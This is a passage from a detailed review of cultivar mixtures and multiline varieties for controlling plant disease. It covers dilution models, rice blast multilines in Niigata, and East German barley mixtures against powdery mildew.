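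A mixture should control disease better if each variety is susceptible to a different race, because every variety then protects the others. In an equal mixture of four such varieties, each race can infect only a quarter of the plants. The model in *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?* (2014) shows that a mixture of two varieties, each attacked by its own specialised strain, can have less disease than either variety grown alone, over a range of proportions. Adding more varieties reduces disease further in the model.

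### When healthy leaf runs out

Leonard's formula overstates the benefit once much of the crop is diseased, because it leaves out the slowing that the logistic equation describes. Take again a pure stand in which disease increases at 0.2 per day, and suppose that a generation lasts ten days. With half the plants immune, the rate is 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13 per day. If both epidemics start with one ten-thousandth of the susceptible leaf diseased, they develop as follows:

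| Day | Diseased leaf, pure stand | Diseased leaf, susceptible plants in mixture | Reduction | Reduction by Leonard's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 75% | 75% |
| 40 | 23% | 1.8% | 92% | 94% |
| 60 | 94% | 20% | 78% | 98% |
| 80 | 99.9% | 78% | 22% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 2% | 99.9% |

The two curves diverge until about day 60, then converge because the pure stand has almost no healthy leaf left to infect while the mixture still has plenty. Mundt describes this as the usual pattern in the field. The measured reduction in disease would therefore be 92% on day 40 but 22% on day 80. The susceptible plants in the mixture reach 20% disease three weeks later than those in the pure stand, which would help the farmer because cereals need green leaves while their grain fills.

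In a wheat trial that Mundt discusses, the plots had 40% susceptible and 60% resistant plants. The exponential model predicted 75% less stem rust than in a pure stand, but the reduction in the field was much smaller. When Mundt's group recalculated the prediction with logistic growth, it fell to 26%, very close to the observed value. Stem rust usually arrives late and then increases fast, so it has few generations before healthy leaf runs out. Other epidemics probably fall between the two models, because spells of unfavourable weather interrupt them.

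It is hard to say whether mixtures work better in bad disease years, because that depends on why the epidemic is severe. If it started early, the fungus has more generations and dilution has more time to build up. But if huge numbers of spores arrived at once, healthy leaf runs out sooner and the mixture helps less.

### How fast a patch of disease spreads

Many epidemics start from a small patch of diseased plants, called a focus, and spread outwards. Van den Bosch, Verhaar and colleagues (1990), in *Focus Expansion in Plant Disease. IV*, derived a rule for the speed at which the edge of a focus advances through a fine mixture of susceptible and resistant plants:

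v = v₁ + k ln m

Here v₁ is the speed in a pure susceptible stand and k is a constant. The speed again depends on the logarithm of the susceptible share, so each halving of that share reduces the speed by the same amount.

Buiel, Verhaar and colleagues (1989), in *Effect of cultivar mixtures on the wave velocity*, measured the speed for yellow rust in the Netherlands. They set out square plots of 121 pots of wheat, placed two infected pots in the middle of each and counted lesions every week. The plots stood at least 70 metres apart in a field of oilseed rape, which kept them from infecting one another. With k set at 1.44, the formula fits the measurements closely:

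| Susceptible plants | Measured speed (cm per day) | Speed from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 50% | 1.99 | 2.02 |
| 33% | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.70 |

A focus in the equal mixture would cover about 43% of the area of one in the pure stand, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. A second method of calculating the speed gave higher and less precise figures, but these also followed the logarithm closely. The weather was poor for yellow rust, and an earlier experiment had found a speed of 9 centimetres per day in a pure stand.

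The rule assumes that a focus eventually expands at a constant speed, which may be true only over short distances. Mundt reports that yellow rust in wheat sped up as it spread over 33 metres, more so in a pure stand than in a mixture. If so, the mixture's advantage grows with distance, and large fields should benefit more than small ones.

In *Host diversification may split epidemic spread into two successive fronts*, Hamelin, Mammeri and colleagues modelled a field with two races of the pathogen, an ordinary one and one able to overcome the resistant plants. When an intermediate share of the plants was resistant, the ordinary race could spread first and the resistance-breaking race could follow in a slower second wave.

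### What weakens the effect

Dilution does nothing to spores that land back on the plant that produced them. If a share a of the spores stays on the same plant, called autoinfection, and the rest scatter at random, disease on susceptible plants falls each generation by a factor of

a + (1 − a)m

instead of m. In an equal mixture where half the spores stay at home, the factor is 0.75. After three generations the susceptible plants then have 42% as much disease as in a pure stand, instead of 12.5%. The loss is the same as if the other plants in the mixture were half as susceptible instead of immune.

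Autoinfection is higher on large plants and in diseases whose spores travel only short distances. Wind can carry rust spores for kilometres, while spores in rain splash rarely travel more than a metre. Expanding lesions have a similar effect, because they infect more of a plant that is already susceptible. Yellow rust lesions expand a lot, while leaf rust lesions stay small. In experiments with the same conditions and generation time for both diseases, mixtures reduced leaf rust about twice as much as yellow rust. In field trials, mixtures reduced both about equally, but the varieties used may not have differed usefully in their resistance to leaf rust.

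Large patches of one variety also weaken dilution, because most spores then land on plants of the same type. Garrett and Mundt measure patch size by the genotype unit area, the ground occupied by one independent block of genetically identical plants. This is the area of a single plant in a well-mixed field and of a whole row if varieties alternate by row. Clumping plants of the same variety usually makes a mixture less effective. For example, random mixtures of two sorghum varieties controlled two leaf diseases better than alternating rows did. However, patch size matters much less when disease starts from a single focus, and computer simulations suggest that large patches can give good control if there are enough of them.

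Finally, mixing varieties does less to slow an epidemic when many spores arrive from other fields. A susceptible plant in a mixture catches about as many of these spores as one in a pure stand, because the mixture could not reduce their numbers in earlier generations of the pathogen. In one part of Ecuador where farmers grow potatoes all year, so many spores of late blight, a potato disease, arrived from outside that they hid any effect of mixing varieties. Mixtures had a greater effect at another Ecuadorian site, farther from commercial potato fields.

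### Why small plots can understate the benefit

The same problem affects experiments. Researchers usually compare a mixture with a pure stand of the susceptible variety a few metres away. By midseason the pure stand produces far more spores than the mixture, and some blow into it. The mixture then looks more diseased than it would in a farmer's field, while the pure stand loses spores and may look slightly healthier. This interference also affects trials of fungicides and partial resistance, but those methods often slow the growth of the fungus inside the leaf too, and extra spores do not change that effect.

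Researchers also tend to start epidemics with heavy doses of spores, so that every plot becomes diseased. Healthy leaf then runs out after fewer generations, so dilution has less time to slow the epidemic. If the starting dose in the earlier example were 1% of the leaf instead of 0.01%, the pure stand would reach half diseased after 23 days instead of 46.

Plot size may help explain why two studies of related tree rusts found different benefits from mixing. Mixtures of willows had at least 50% less rust than expected, while mixtures of poplars had at most 10% less for most of the season. The willow plots were at least half a hectare and became infected naturally. The poplar plots measured 2.8 by 3 metres, and the researchers infected them heavily. The willow mixtures also contained more plant types, and their resistance may have been better matched to the local rust, so plot size may not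 be the only cause.

Mixtures also appear to reduce disease when grown over large areas. In small-plot studies, they reduced disease by about 50% on average, according to Garrett and Mundt, while rice mixtures across 812 hectares in Yunnan, China, reduced blast by 92–95%. Barley mildew also declined in East Germany as mixtures spread across most of the crop. When most farmers in a district sow mixtures, each field receives fewer spores from its neighbours, an effect that small plots cannot reproduce. But the small-plot and large-scale results come from different crops and diseases, and Mundt warns that researchers are less likely to publish trials in which mixtures failed.

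### Rain splash, insects and soil

Diseases spread by rain splash lack several of the features that help mixtures work. In Septoria tritici blotch, for example, most spores land close to their source, a generation takes about three weeks, and most resistance is partial. De Vallavieille-Pope reports that mixtures reduced this disease and a related one by 6–27% in field experiments, compared with 40–80% for cereal rusts and mildew.

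Vincent, Hill and Parnell (2025), in *Modelling the effectiveness of Integrated Pest Management strategies*, assumed that mixing varieties reduces Septoria by 9%, the average from an analysis of many trials. In their model of an unsprayed wheat field, mixing lowered the peak share of infectious leaf from 14.0% to 12.9%, while sowing a week later lowered it to 7.9%. A grower with a very susceptible variety might gain more from mixing, because the 9% comes from a comparison with the most widely grown varieties, many of which are already fairly resistant.

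Mixtures have worked better against barley scald, which also spreads by splash. In *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control*, Newton and Skelsey (2023) sowed three pairs of barley varieties near Dundee, Scotland, each in nine different proportions. Of the 27 mixtures, 25 had less disease than the weighted average of their components in pure stands. Mixtures with only 5% of the second variety had 25% less disease on average. The reduction rose to 35% with 10% of the second variety, 49% with 20% and a maximum of 58% with 35%. A grower could therefore keep mostly to a preferred variety and still get much of the benefit. But the trial covered one season, in which scald arrived late, so other sites and years may give different figures.

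A mixture's effect on insect-borne viruses also depends on how the insect behaves. Mundt describes a three-year study of oats in which an equal mixture of susceptible and resistant varieties had about as little yellow dwarf virus as the resistant variety alone. The aphids that carry this virus moved more often in the mixture and stayed on each plant for less time. They need to feed for several hours to infect a plant, so the shorter stays may have made them less effective carriers. A virus that insects can transmit within minutes could spread faster under the same conditions. For cassava, the model in *Optimizing crop varietal mixtures for viral disease management* suggests that resistant plants could protect susceptible ones from brown streak disease but not from mosaic disease, although whiteflies carry both.

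Soil-borne diseases usually have fewer rounds of spread in a season, so dilution has less time to work. *Optimizing Clubroot Management and the Role of Canola Cultivar Mixtures* makes this point about clubroot, a disease of canola roots.

### How many varieties, and in what proportions

Adding varieties does not always reduce disease, although it should according to the models. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Plant Disease Management in Agricultural Ecosystems Through Rational In-Crop Diversification*, grew six potato varieties in Yunnan, alone and in mixtures of two to six. Adding varieties reduced late blight further, until the effect began to level off. But Vidal, Saint-Jean and colleagues (2020), in *Cultivar mixture effects on disease and yield remain despite diversity*, found no such trend in three years of wheat trials near Paris, with 72 to 90 mixtures each year. Average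 disease severity did not change as the number of varieties rose from two to eight, although results varied less between mixtures.

The fungus may explain the difference. More varieties help if each is susceptible to a different race, because each race can then infect a smaller share of the field. If the same races infect all the susceptible varieties, the amount of disease depends on the total share of susceptible plants. In the French trials every variety appeared in the same number of mixtures, so this share was about the same on average whether a mixture had two varieties or eight. Vidal and colleagues found that mixtures with a smaller share of susceptible varieties had less disease.

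The best proportions also depend on the aim. Wang and colleagues tested two pairs of potato varieties, changing the proportions in steps of 10%. Mixing reduced late blight by an average of 10.2% in the more susceptible pair and 5.7% in the more resistant one. In the more susceptible pair, total disease was lowest when the more susceptible variety made up about 31% of the plants. The reduction compared with pure stands was largest at about 61%, because a higher share of that variety also raises the disease expected without mixing. A farmer who wants the least disease would plant less of the susceptible variety, while one who needs it for its yield or quality can plant more and still gain some protection.

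## Multiline cultivars in oats, wheat and rice

A farmer who mixes existing varieties has to accept their differences in height, ripening date and grain quality. A multiline avoids most of these differences because it consists of near-isogenic lines, copies of one cultivar that differ from it in little more than a single resistance gene. The crop therefore ripens and sells like a pure stand, but its plants carry different resistance genes, and a spore may land on any of them.

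### Jensen's and Borlaug's proposals

In 1952, Neal Jensen, an oat breeder at Cornell University, proposed making cultivars by blending pure lines that matched in height, ripening and appearance but differed in their other genes. He expected a blend to resist disease better, yield more steadily, suit a wider range of conditions and stay in use longer than a single line.

In 1953, shortly after stem rust race 15B had spread through North America, Norman Borlaug, then breeding wheat in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation, proposed a narrower scheme. Breeders would cross many different stem rust resistance genes separately into one good wheat and mix the resulting lines. Ishikawa's doctoral thesis on rice multilines, *イネいもち病菌レースの動態解明によるコシヒカリマルチラインの永続的利用技術の開発* (2024), describes Borlaug's 1959 version, in which breeders would survey the races present and adjust the proportions of the lines to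 match.

Jensen's blend varies in many genes and needs no special breeding, so it is close to a modern variety mixture. Borlaug's multiline varies only in resistance, but breeders can replace one line without changing the cultivar that farmers know. Most later multilines followed Borlaug's method.

### Backcrossing and the time it takes

To build each line, a breeder crosses the chosen cultivar, called the recurrent parent, with a plant that has the desired resistance gene. The offspring get half their genes from each. The breeder then crosses them back to the recurrent parent, which halves the other plant's contribution, and repeats this several times. After n backcrosses, the average share of the recurrent parent's genes is

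1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

| Cross | Average share from the recurrent parent |
|---|---|
| First cross | 50% |
| 1st backcross | 75% |
| 2nd backcross | 87.5% |
| 3rd backcross | 93.8% |
| 4th backcross | 96.9% |
| 5th backcross | 98.4% |
| 6th backcross | 99.2% |
| 7th backcross | 99.6% |

Half the seedlings from each backcross inherit the resistance gene, so the breeder exposes them to the fungus and keeps those that stay healthy. After the last backcross, each selected plant has one copy of the gene, so the breeder lets these plants fertilise themselves and keeps the offspring that breed true for it. The percentages in the table are averages over the whole genome. DNA close to the resistance gene takes longer to replace, because selecting for the gene also selects for the DNA around it.

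Breeders in Niigata, Japan, made rice lines from the cultivar Koshihikari that closely matched it. In trials reported by Kasaneyama (2018) in *コシヒカリ新潟BLの開発とその利用*, a review of the lines' development and use, the first four came into ear within a day of Koshihikari. They stood 90 to 93 centimetres tall (Koshihikari stood 91) and yielded 5.8 to 6.1 tonnes per hectare (Koshihikari yielded 6.0).

But a perfect copy is only as good as the cultivar it copies. The Niigata breeders made their first crosses in 1986, and farmers received the seed in 2005. A later line, begun in 1996, entered the mixture in 2016. If other breeders raise yields by 1% a year and a multiline takes ten years to build, it will start out about 10% behind the newest cultivars. Switching to a better parent means repeating the crosses. Breeders can shorten the delay, but not remove it, by using DNA markers to identify the seedlings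 that have already recovered most of the parent's genes. A multiline therefore makes most sense for a crop whose buyers want an old cultivar.

### Iowa oats, Colombian wheat and coffee

Kenneth Frey and Artie Browning at Iowa State University bred multilines against crown rust of oats. In *Breeding Multiline Oat Varieties for Iowa*, Browning, Frey and Grindeland (1964) described rust races that could increase by 50% a day in late June. At that rate, one lesion becomes 58 in ten days. Iowa's oats had also been very uniform. In 1948, the breeder H. C. Murphy's cultivar Clinton covered 5.6 million acres (2.3 million hectares) of the state, or 95% of its oat area, according to his obituary in the Oat Newsletter (1969).

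The first Iowa multilines came out in 1968. Frey, Browning and Grindeland (1970), in *New Multiline Oats*, called them the first multiline oats in the world. M68 and M69 belonged to a midseason series whose recurrent parent was an oat of the Clinton type, so the breeders were copying a type that had dominated Iowa twenty years earlier. A parallel, earlier-ripening series ran into the 1970s and included E77, which Carson later used to test how crown rust evolves in a multiline.

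The Iowa breeders allowed lines that were susceptible to some races. Breeders call this a "dirty crop" because some plants in the field will be diseased, whereas all the lines in a "clean crop" resist all the common races. A dirty crop lets breeders keep using genes that some races have already overcome. Mundt notes that some multilines have had as many as 8 to 12 lines. This is far more than a farmer would mix, but it is practical when one organisation maintains the lines and supplies the blend to seed growers.

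Mundt, who counts multilines as mixtures, writes that nobody reported yield losses from disease in mixtures under extensive commercial use. He treats this as casual observation, since farmers had no pure stands beside the mixtures for comparison. The multilines did not change how breeders produced oats elsewhere, and oat growing dwindled in Iowa as farmers turned to maize and soybeans.

In wheat, the Rockefeller Foundation's programme in Colombia released Miramar 63 in 1963, a blend of ten lines chosen for resistance to yellow rust and stem rust. Within about two years, stem rust had overcome two of the lines. The breeders removed those two, added others from their reserve and released the new blend as Miramar 65. Borlaug had planned for this kind of replacement, which spared farmers a change of cultivar. It also showed that a multiline needs continued support from a breeding programme for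 as long as farmers grow it.

Colombian breeders later used the same idea on a much larger scale in coffee, which growers cannot replant every year. In 1982 they released the variety Colombia, a blend of similar-looking lines whose resistance to coffee rust came from a hybrid found on Timor. Mundt reports 350,000 hectares of coffee multilines in the country. He considers their effect on the disease impossible to evaluate, because the programme was meant to protect the crop before rust arrived. Rust reached Colombia in 1983, and breeders later replaced the variety with Castillo, another blend from the same cross. The coffee programme provides little evidence about the effect of mixing itself, because most of the plants were resistant and would probably have had little rust in separate fields too.

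### The first rice multilines

Japanese breeders turned to multilines after blast overcame several rice cultivars, each protected by a single gene, within a few years of release. A chapter by S. Koizumi in Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001), *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, lists near-isogenic lines from 15 cultivars, some still in development. In the Japanese trials Koizumi compiled, equal mixtures of rice lines or cultivars averaged 52% less leaf blast and 26% less panicle blast than their components grown alone. Panicle blast, which directly reduces the harvest, is harder to control partly because races that cannot infect a line's leaves can still cause some lesions on its panicles.

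Farmers wanted a multiline to work as well as their fungicides. Koizumi compared mixtures of the susceptible cultivar Sasanishiki and a resistant version of it with a sprayed stand of Sasanishiki. When half the plants were resistant, leaf blast was about as low as in the sprayed stand, but panicle blast was worse. When three-quarters were resistant, the mixture controlled both as well as the fungicide did. In other Japanese trials, the required share of resistant plants was similar, at 70–80%.

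Miyagi Prefecture released Japan's first rice multiline, Sasanishiki BL, in 1995 ("BL" stands for blast-resistant lines). It had three lines, and the prefecture followed Borlaug's method of changing the blend as the races changed. In the second year, field surveys found a race that could infect all three lines. The prefecture added a fourth line in 1997, and by 1998 a race that could infect that line had also appeared. Mew and colleagues nevertheless report little damage. The new races were rare, the weather did not favour blast, and farmers still sprayed once against panicle blast. Ordinary rice received four or five treatments.

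Sasanishiki BL's area peaked at 5,453 hectares in 1997 and fell to 804 by 2000, and farmers no longer grow it. Ishikawa's thesis suggests that the small area may have helped the multiline last, because few spores of the new races survived to start disease the next year. Since 2003, Toyama Prefecture has grown about 300 hectares of a multiline of another cultivar, Koshihikari, as a clean crop made up entirely of resistant lines.

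### Koshihikari BL in Niigata

Niigata's multiline was on a different scale. Koshihikari is very susceptible to blast, but Japanese consumers prize its taste, and it has been the country's most widely planted rice every year since 1979. Niigata was the first prefecture to recommend it, in 1956, and by 2004 it covered 82% of the rice area there. Buyers wanted this particular variety, so the time it took to build a multiline mattered little.

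In *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*, Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues (2022) describe how the prefecture prepared to introduce the multiline, Koshihikari BL. It compared the multiline with Koshihikari in 594 fields in 2003 and 622 in 2004, checking uniformity, taste and disease. In 2005 it replaced the seed supply all at once, and farmers planted Koshihikari BL on 94,000 hectares.

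The seed always contains four lines. Two of them, with the genes Pia and Pii, make up 10% and 20% of the mixture and are susceptible to common local races. The other 70% consists of two lines with genes that still work against those races. With two resistant lines, one should still protect its share of the field if a mutation lets the fungus infect the other.

The prefecture's staff grow the four lines separately and blend the seed by weight in two-tonne batches. Seed growers multiply the blend for a season before ordinary farmers receive it. The lines must therefore be chosen at least two years before they reach commercial fields.

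This delay shaped how the prefecture uses the multiline. Ishikawa and colleagues report that the resistant lines are changed every two to three years on the basis of annual race surveys. According to the more precise account in Ishikawa's thesis, the prefecture plans the changes in advance and uses the surveys to check whether the next blend is still suitable. If it waited for a new race to appear before choosing a replacement, the race could spread for years before the new seed reached farmers. Keeping enough seed of every line for an emergency would also be expensive.

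The planned rotation departed from Borlaug's method, but Niigata had little choice because only five resistance genes were effective against the local races. The prefecture would have to reuse genes, which would work only if the races virulent on them had become rare in the meantime.

### How the races responded

The switch to the multiline quickly changed which races of the fungus were common. The most common race before 2005, 001.0, could infect Koshihikari but none of the multiline's components. When Koshihikari disappeared from most fields, the share of the rice area susceptible to this race fell from 81.7% to 1.8%. The race fell from 39.7% of the fungus population in 2004 to 4.9% in 2005, and surveys no longer found it in 2007. Two races virulent on Pii replaced it.

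In one district of the mountain town of Yuzawa, however, race 001.0 recovered to 59% of samples in 2007. Researchers grew seedlings from 71 fields, exposed them to the race, and found that 28% of the fields were planted with the original Koshihikari and another 6% with a mixture of original and new seed. The race had disappeared from the district's samples by 2012.

Races that could overcome the resistant lines soon appeared as well. Researchers found a few samples of them in Yuzawa in 2006, but none there the next year. The prefecture-wide survey first detected one after the switch in 2008, at a single site, and by 2009 such races were common in parts of several municipalities. The most instructive was race 307.2, which is virulent on the susceptible lines and on both Pita-2 and Pib. Ishikawa's surveys followed it in the city of Tōkamachi:

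| Years | Resistant lines in the seed | Plants race 307.2 could infect | Its share of samples in Tōkamachi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Pita-2 50%, Piz 20% | 80% | not surveyed |
| 2008–2009 | Pib 50%, Piz 20% | 80% | 38.5% (2009) |
| 2010 | Pita-2 35%, Pib 35% | 100% | 86.2% |
| 2011–2013 | Piz 35%, Piz-t 35% | 30% | 19.6%, 2.0%, 1.1% |
| 2014–2015 | Pita-2 35%, Piz-t 35% | 65% | 0% |
| 2016–2018 | Piz 35%, Pit 35% | 30% | 0% |
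| 2019–2021 | Pita-2 35%, Piz-t 35% | 65% | 0% (2019) |

The 2010 blend happened to combine the two genes that this race could overcome, so every plant in a multiline field was susceptible to it. The prefecture changed both resistant lines the next year. The race could then infect only the 30% of plants that the ordinary races could also infect, and it had disappeared from the samples by the time Pita-2 returned to the blend in 2014.

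On Sado, an island in the prefecture, briefly withdrawing the Piz gene did not eliminate the race virulent on it. The race fell to 0.6% of samples in 2010, when the seed had no Piz line, but rose to 30.9% after the line returned in 2011. It disappeared only after the prefecture withdrew the gene again in 2014, this time for two years.

It is unclear why the virulent races faded so fast. Ishikawa calculated that they would have behaved roughly as observed if they had multiplied at about 60% of the rate of the ordinary races. But laboratory comparisons have given conflicting results on whether virulence slows blast at all, and crown rust of oats keeps virulences it no longer needs. Fungus arriving from elsewhere, for example on new seed, could also have diluted the local population. The prefecture's advice on treatment changed too. Until 2009 it recommended one treatment, against either leaf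 or panicle blast, in districts prone to the disease, and many farmers there left leaf blast untreated. From 2010 it recommended treating leaf blast, usually in the seedling boxes, which would have limited the virulent races whatever the seed contained.

Ishikawa and colleagues used a computer model to support their choice of lines. They simulated 15 years of severe epidemics a thousand times, with a mutation rate of one in 100,000. The model correctly predicted which two races would dominate, and no race able to infect all the lines emerged. However, each new race they specified could overcome only one of the resistant lines' genes. In the field in 2010, race 307.2 could infect every plant in the blend then in use, though not every line the prefecture owned.

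The outbreaks also raise doubts about the susceptible 30%. The planners included these plants partly because they expected induced resistance and a more stable mix of races. Ishikawa and colleagues still suggest that ordinary races multiplying on the susceptible plants could hold back new ones. Ishikawa is more sceptical in the thesis, because the virulent races became dominant locally despite these plants. Lesions on them can also produce virulent mutants beside resistant plants that only the mutants can infect. If all the lines were resistant, any diseased plant would be an immediate sign of a new race. But the present blend has worked, and nobody has compared it with an all-resistant one in Niigata.

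### How much the multiline reduced blast

Blast became much rarer after 2005. Ishikawa and colleagues report that average leaf blast fell from 46.1% in 1995–2004 to 9.5% in 2005–2019, and average panicle blast from 52.9% to 9.6%. These are reductions of 79% and 82%. (The paper's abstract gives 2004 as the baseline for them, but they match the ten-year averages.)

This is a before-and-after comparison, and blast also declined in places without a large multiline. Ishikawa's thesis compares the area affected in 1990–2004 with that in 2005–2020. In Niigata, leaf blast fell to 19% of its earlier area and panicle blast to 18%. In five neighbouring prefectures, the averages were 46% and 51%. If Niigata had followed its neighbours, leaf blast would have covered about 28,000 hectares a year instead of 11,500. This suggests the multiline had a large effect, though smaller than Niigata's total decline.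 But the neighbours varied widely. Blast fell even further in Toyama, to 9% and 5%, and Toyama's multiline was far too small to explain that. The region has had no year of severe leaf blast since 2005, probably because of the weather.

Blast fell even though farmers were spraying much less fungicide, which would normally lead to more of the disease, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the weather alone. Ishikawa and colleagues give the reduction in fungicide use as two-thirds in their abstract but one-third in the main text. The two-thirds figure is correct, because the thesis's estimates from fungicide shipments put the treated area in 2017–2021 at an average of 33.5% of the 2004 level.

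### Seed, labels and practice since 2019

The multiline depends on continuous public work. Niigata's researchers tested about 1,900 samples of the fungus a year for surveys and experiments, and officials control the seed. The labels also took some negotiation. Farmers buy seed marked "Koshihikari BL", but shoppers buy milled rice marked "Koshihikari", because inspectors cannot tell the grains apart by eye. According to Kasaneyama, officials worried that without a careful explanation consumers might take "BL" to mean genetically modified or blended rice. DNA tests can distinguish the multiline from Koshihikari grown elsewhere, which helps protect the Niigata brand.

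From 2019 to 2021 the resistant lines were those with Pita-2 and Piz-t, and the plan was to alternate this pair with Piz and Pit every three years. Surveys still occasionally found virulent races, but these did not become common. The multiline's share of Niigata's rice area had fallen to 58.4% by 2021, partly because the prefecture advised farmers to rely less on one variety and partly because larger farms wanted to spread out their harvest. Farmers were still sowing it in 2026. That February, the Jōetsu regional agricultural promotion council's *令和８年産｢上越地域米｣栽培技術情報（臨時号）* (2026) advised growers to soak their Koshihikari BL seed for longer than usual because it was unusually dormant.

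## Barley mixtures against powdery mildew in Europe

In the 1980s East Germany came to sow nearly all its spring barley as mixtures of ordinary varieties, which took far less time to assemble than Niigata's near-isogenic lines. The mixtures were meant to control powdery mildew, which suits this approach because its generations are short. In the mildew trials that Mundt cites, mixtures reduced the disease by anywhere from 4% to 89%, so their effect depends heavily on which varieties are mixed.

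### Why East Germany adopted mixtures

Spring barley covered only about 400,000 hectares of East Germany, but the country's maltsters and brewers depended on it. Klaus Skadow and Horst Zimmermann, who worked on the mixtures, described what had gone wrong with the crop in *Krankheiten und ihre Bekämpfung* (Nachrichtenblatt für den Pflanzenschutz in der DDR, 1987). Farmers had grown almost nothing but two groups of high-yielding varieties, first Trumpf and Nadja, then Lada, Grit and Gerlinde. The varieties within each group had the same mildew resistance, and new resistance was losing its effect faster and faster. The trend line for yields in official trials fell from 8.1 tonnes per hectare in 1979 to 7.4 in 1981, and farm yields fell too.

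Replacing each failed variety with a new one no longer worked. Wolfe lists the high cost of western fungicides among the government's reasons for choosing mixtures instead of spraying. Relying on fungicides also looked risky, because mildew in England was becoming resistant to those that farmers used every year.

Research on malting barley mixtures began in 1980. Plant pathologists, the state variety office, the state seed enterprise and the brewing industry worked together on malting quality, seed production and breeders' rights as well as disease. Nationwide introduction began in 1985 with 135,000 hectares, a third of the crop. The share rose to 46% in 1986 and, according to Mundt, to 92% of fields by 1990, or 360,000 hectares.

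### What the mixtures contained

By 1986 farmers had a choice of four mixtures, each made of four or five varieties in equal parts and recommended for particular types of land. Sorting the varieties by their mildew resistance shows how similar the mixtures were:

| Mildew resistance | Ami | Bemi | Cemi | Demi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mlo | Salome | Salome | Salome | Salome |
| Mla13 | Femina | Defra | Defra | Femina |
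| Mla12 | Nebi | Nebi, Dera (with Mla7 and a third gene) | Nebi | Maresi (possibly with another gene) |
| From a barley called *Hordeum spiti* | Ilka | none | Ilka | Ilka |
| Mla3 and Mla7 | Dorina | none | none | none |

Resistance was reasonably diverse within each mixture, though less so in Bemi, but it hardly differed between mixtures. A mildew race virulent on Mla12, Mla13 and the *Hordeum spiti* resistance could have infected three-quarters of the plants in Cemi, three-fifths in Ami and perhaps three-quarters in Demi. A farmer would therefore have gained little protection by switching from Cemi to Demi, or by growing one of them next to a neighbour's field of the other.

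While the programme was still expanding, Skadow and Zimmermann warned that the similar mixtures, each assigned to its own type of land, were creating large areas with uniform resistance, where mildew would be under strong pressure to adapt. They wanted more diverse resistance genes, less overlap and regular changes in composition. The programme did have a rule, which most countries lacked, that farmers should grow newly released varieties only in mixtures to protect their resistance.

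The variety Salome limited the damage that any new mildew race could do, because it made up a fifth or a quarter of every mixture and its mlo resistance remained effective. Fritsche analysed mildew races from 1978 to 1988 and found virulence on every barley resistance gene tested except mlo.

### How the barley stayed good enough for beer

Maltsters soak barley until it sprouts and then dry it. A mixture of unlike varieties can give uneven malt because the grains take up water or sprout at different speeds. East German breeders avoided this by releasing only varieties of high malting quality, and those who composed the mixtures matched the components for quality. Wolfe reports that maltsters and brewers used the crop successfully and that much of it went to western Europe.

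Later tests also suggest that mixing varieties does not necessarily reduce malt quality. Swanston, Newton and colleagues (2000), in *Malting performance of barley cultivar mixtures from the UK and Poland*, grew British and Polish mixtures alongside their component varieties for two seasons and malted the grain in the laboratory. Three mixtures gave at least as much extract (the part of the malt that dissolves during brewing) as their best component. Because the batches were small, the East German harvests are stronger evidence that mixtures work in a commercial malthouse.

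### How much of the decline came from mixing

At the start of the 1980s, about half of East Germany's barley fields had severe mildew. By 1990 only 10% did, and the share of fields sprayed with fungicide had fallen by about two-thirds. Yields remained high. Because spraying also fell, fungicide cannot explain the decline in mildew.

Mixtures and single varieties were not assigned to districts at random, so the best available comparison is with other countries. Mundt reports no similar decline in mildew in adjacent countries, which did not diversify their barley. A run of weather unfavourable to mildew is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it would have affected both sides of the border.

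The comparison does not separate the effect of mixing from that of better varieties, however. Skadow and Zimmermann date the first relief to the release of Salome in 1982, three years before mixtures were introduced nationwide. Dorina, Femina, Ilka and Defra followed from 1984, and their resistance was still largely effective. If farmers had sown these varieties unmixed, mildew would probably have fallen too, at least for a few years.

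Earlier trials by Wolfe, which the two scientists cite, come closer to isolating the effect because they used the same varieties alone and in four three-way mixtures:

| | Leaf area with mildew | Yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure stands, unsprayed | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| Pure stands, sprayed | 9.2% | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, unsprayed | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, sprayed | 4.1% | 5.2 |

Mixing halved the mildew and raised yield about as much as spraying did. Spraying the mixtures as well added only 0.1 tonnes. Halving the mildew could by itself reduce the number of severely diseased fields by much more than half, since many fields would drop below the level that counts as severe. Mixing therefore probably accounted for a good part of the East German decline, and new resistance genes for much of the rest.

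Farmers kept spraying at first. In 1987 Skadow and Zimmermann complained that many sprayed at the first sign of mildew, whether they had sown a mixture or a single variety. A mixture looks no healthier than a single variety early in an epidemic, and the official threshold for spraying mixtures was barely higher.

The two scientists were interested in a cheaper treatment that Wolfe had tested, coating only a third of the seed with fungicide. Treated and untreated plants of one variety then differ in their resistance to mildew, so a mixture of three varieties behaves like a mixture of six. In the trial, the partly treated mixture yielded 4.98 tonnes per hectare, compared with 5.15 when all the seed was treated and 4.85 when none was. The partly treated mixture's yield did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the trial does not show whether treating a third of the seed is worth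 the money.

### What replaced the mixtures

The mixtures were still controlling mildew when the programme ended with German reunification in 1990. East Germany adopted the West German mark that July, which removed the difficulty of paying for western fungicides. On 3 October West German law, including the plant protection act, took effect in the east, as the East German plant protection institute announced (Biologische Zentralanstalt 1990). The state bodies that had planned the crop lost their role.

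Farmers also had to sell to maltsters who were used to buying single varieties. The Scottish Crop Research Institute lists uneven malt and verification problems among maltsters' reasons for avoiding mixtures. Since western buyers had been buying East German barley for years, habit and purchasing rules probably mattered more than any fault they had found in the malt.

Growers went back to single varieties and used much more fungicide. Wolfe adds that they came to depend too much on mlo. A crop report from the Braugersten-Gemeinschaft (2025), a German malting barley association, still names individual varieties such as Leandra, Lexy and Amidala. It notes increasing mildew in autumn-sown Lexy, while the spring-sown crop was healthy.

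### Denmark's rules and trials

Denmark allowed seed companies to sell spring barley mixtures from 1979, and farmers could choose whether to buy them. L. Munk of the Royal Veterinary and Agricultural University in Copenhagen describes the approval rules in Wolfe's collection of case studies. Each mixture had to contain equal amounts of at least four listed varieties that ripened together, with at least three different sources of mildew resistance among them. Companies also had to choose the varieties to reduce harmful organisms, chiefly mildew, rust and nematodes.

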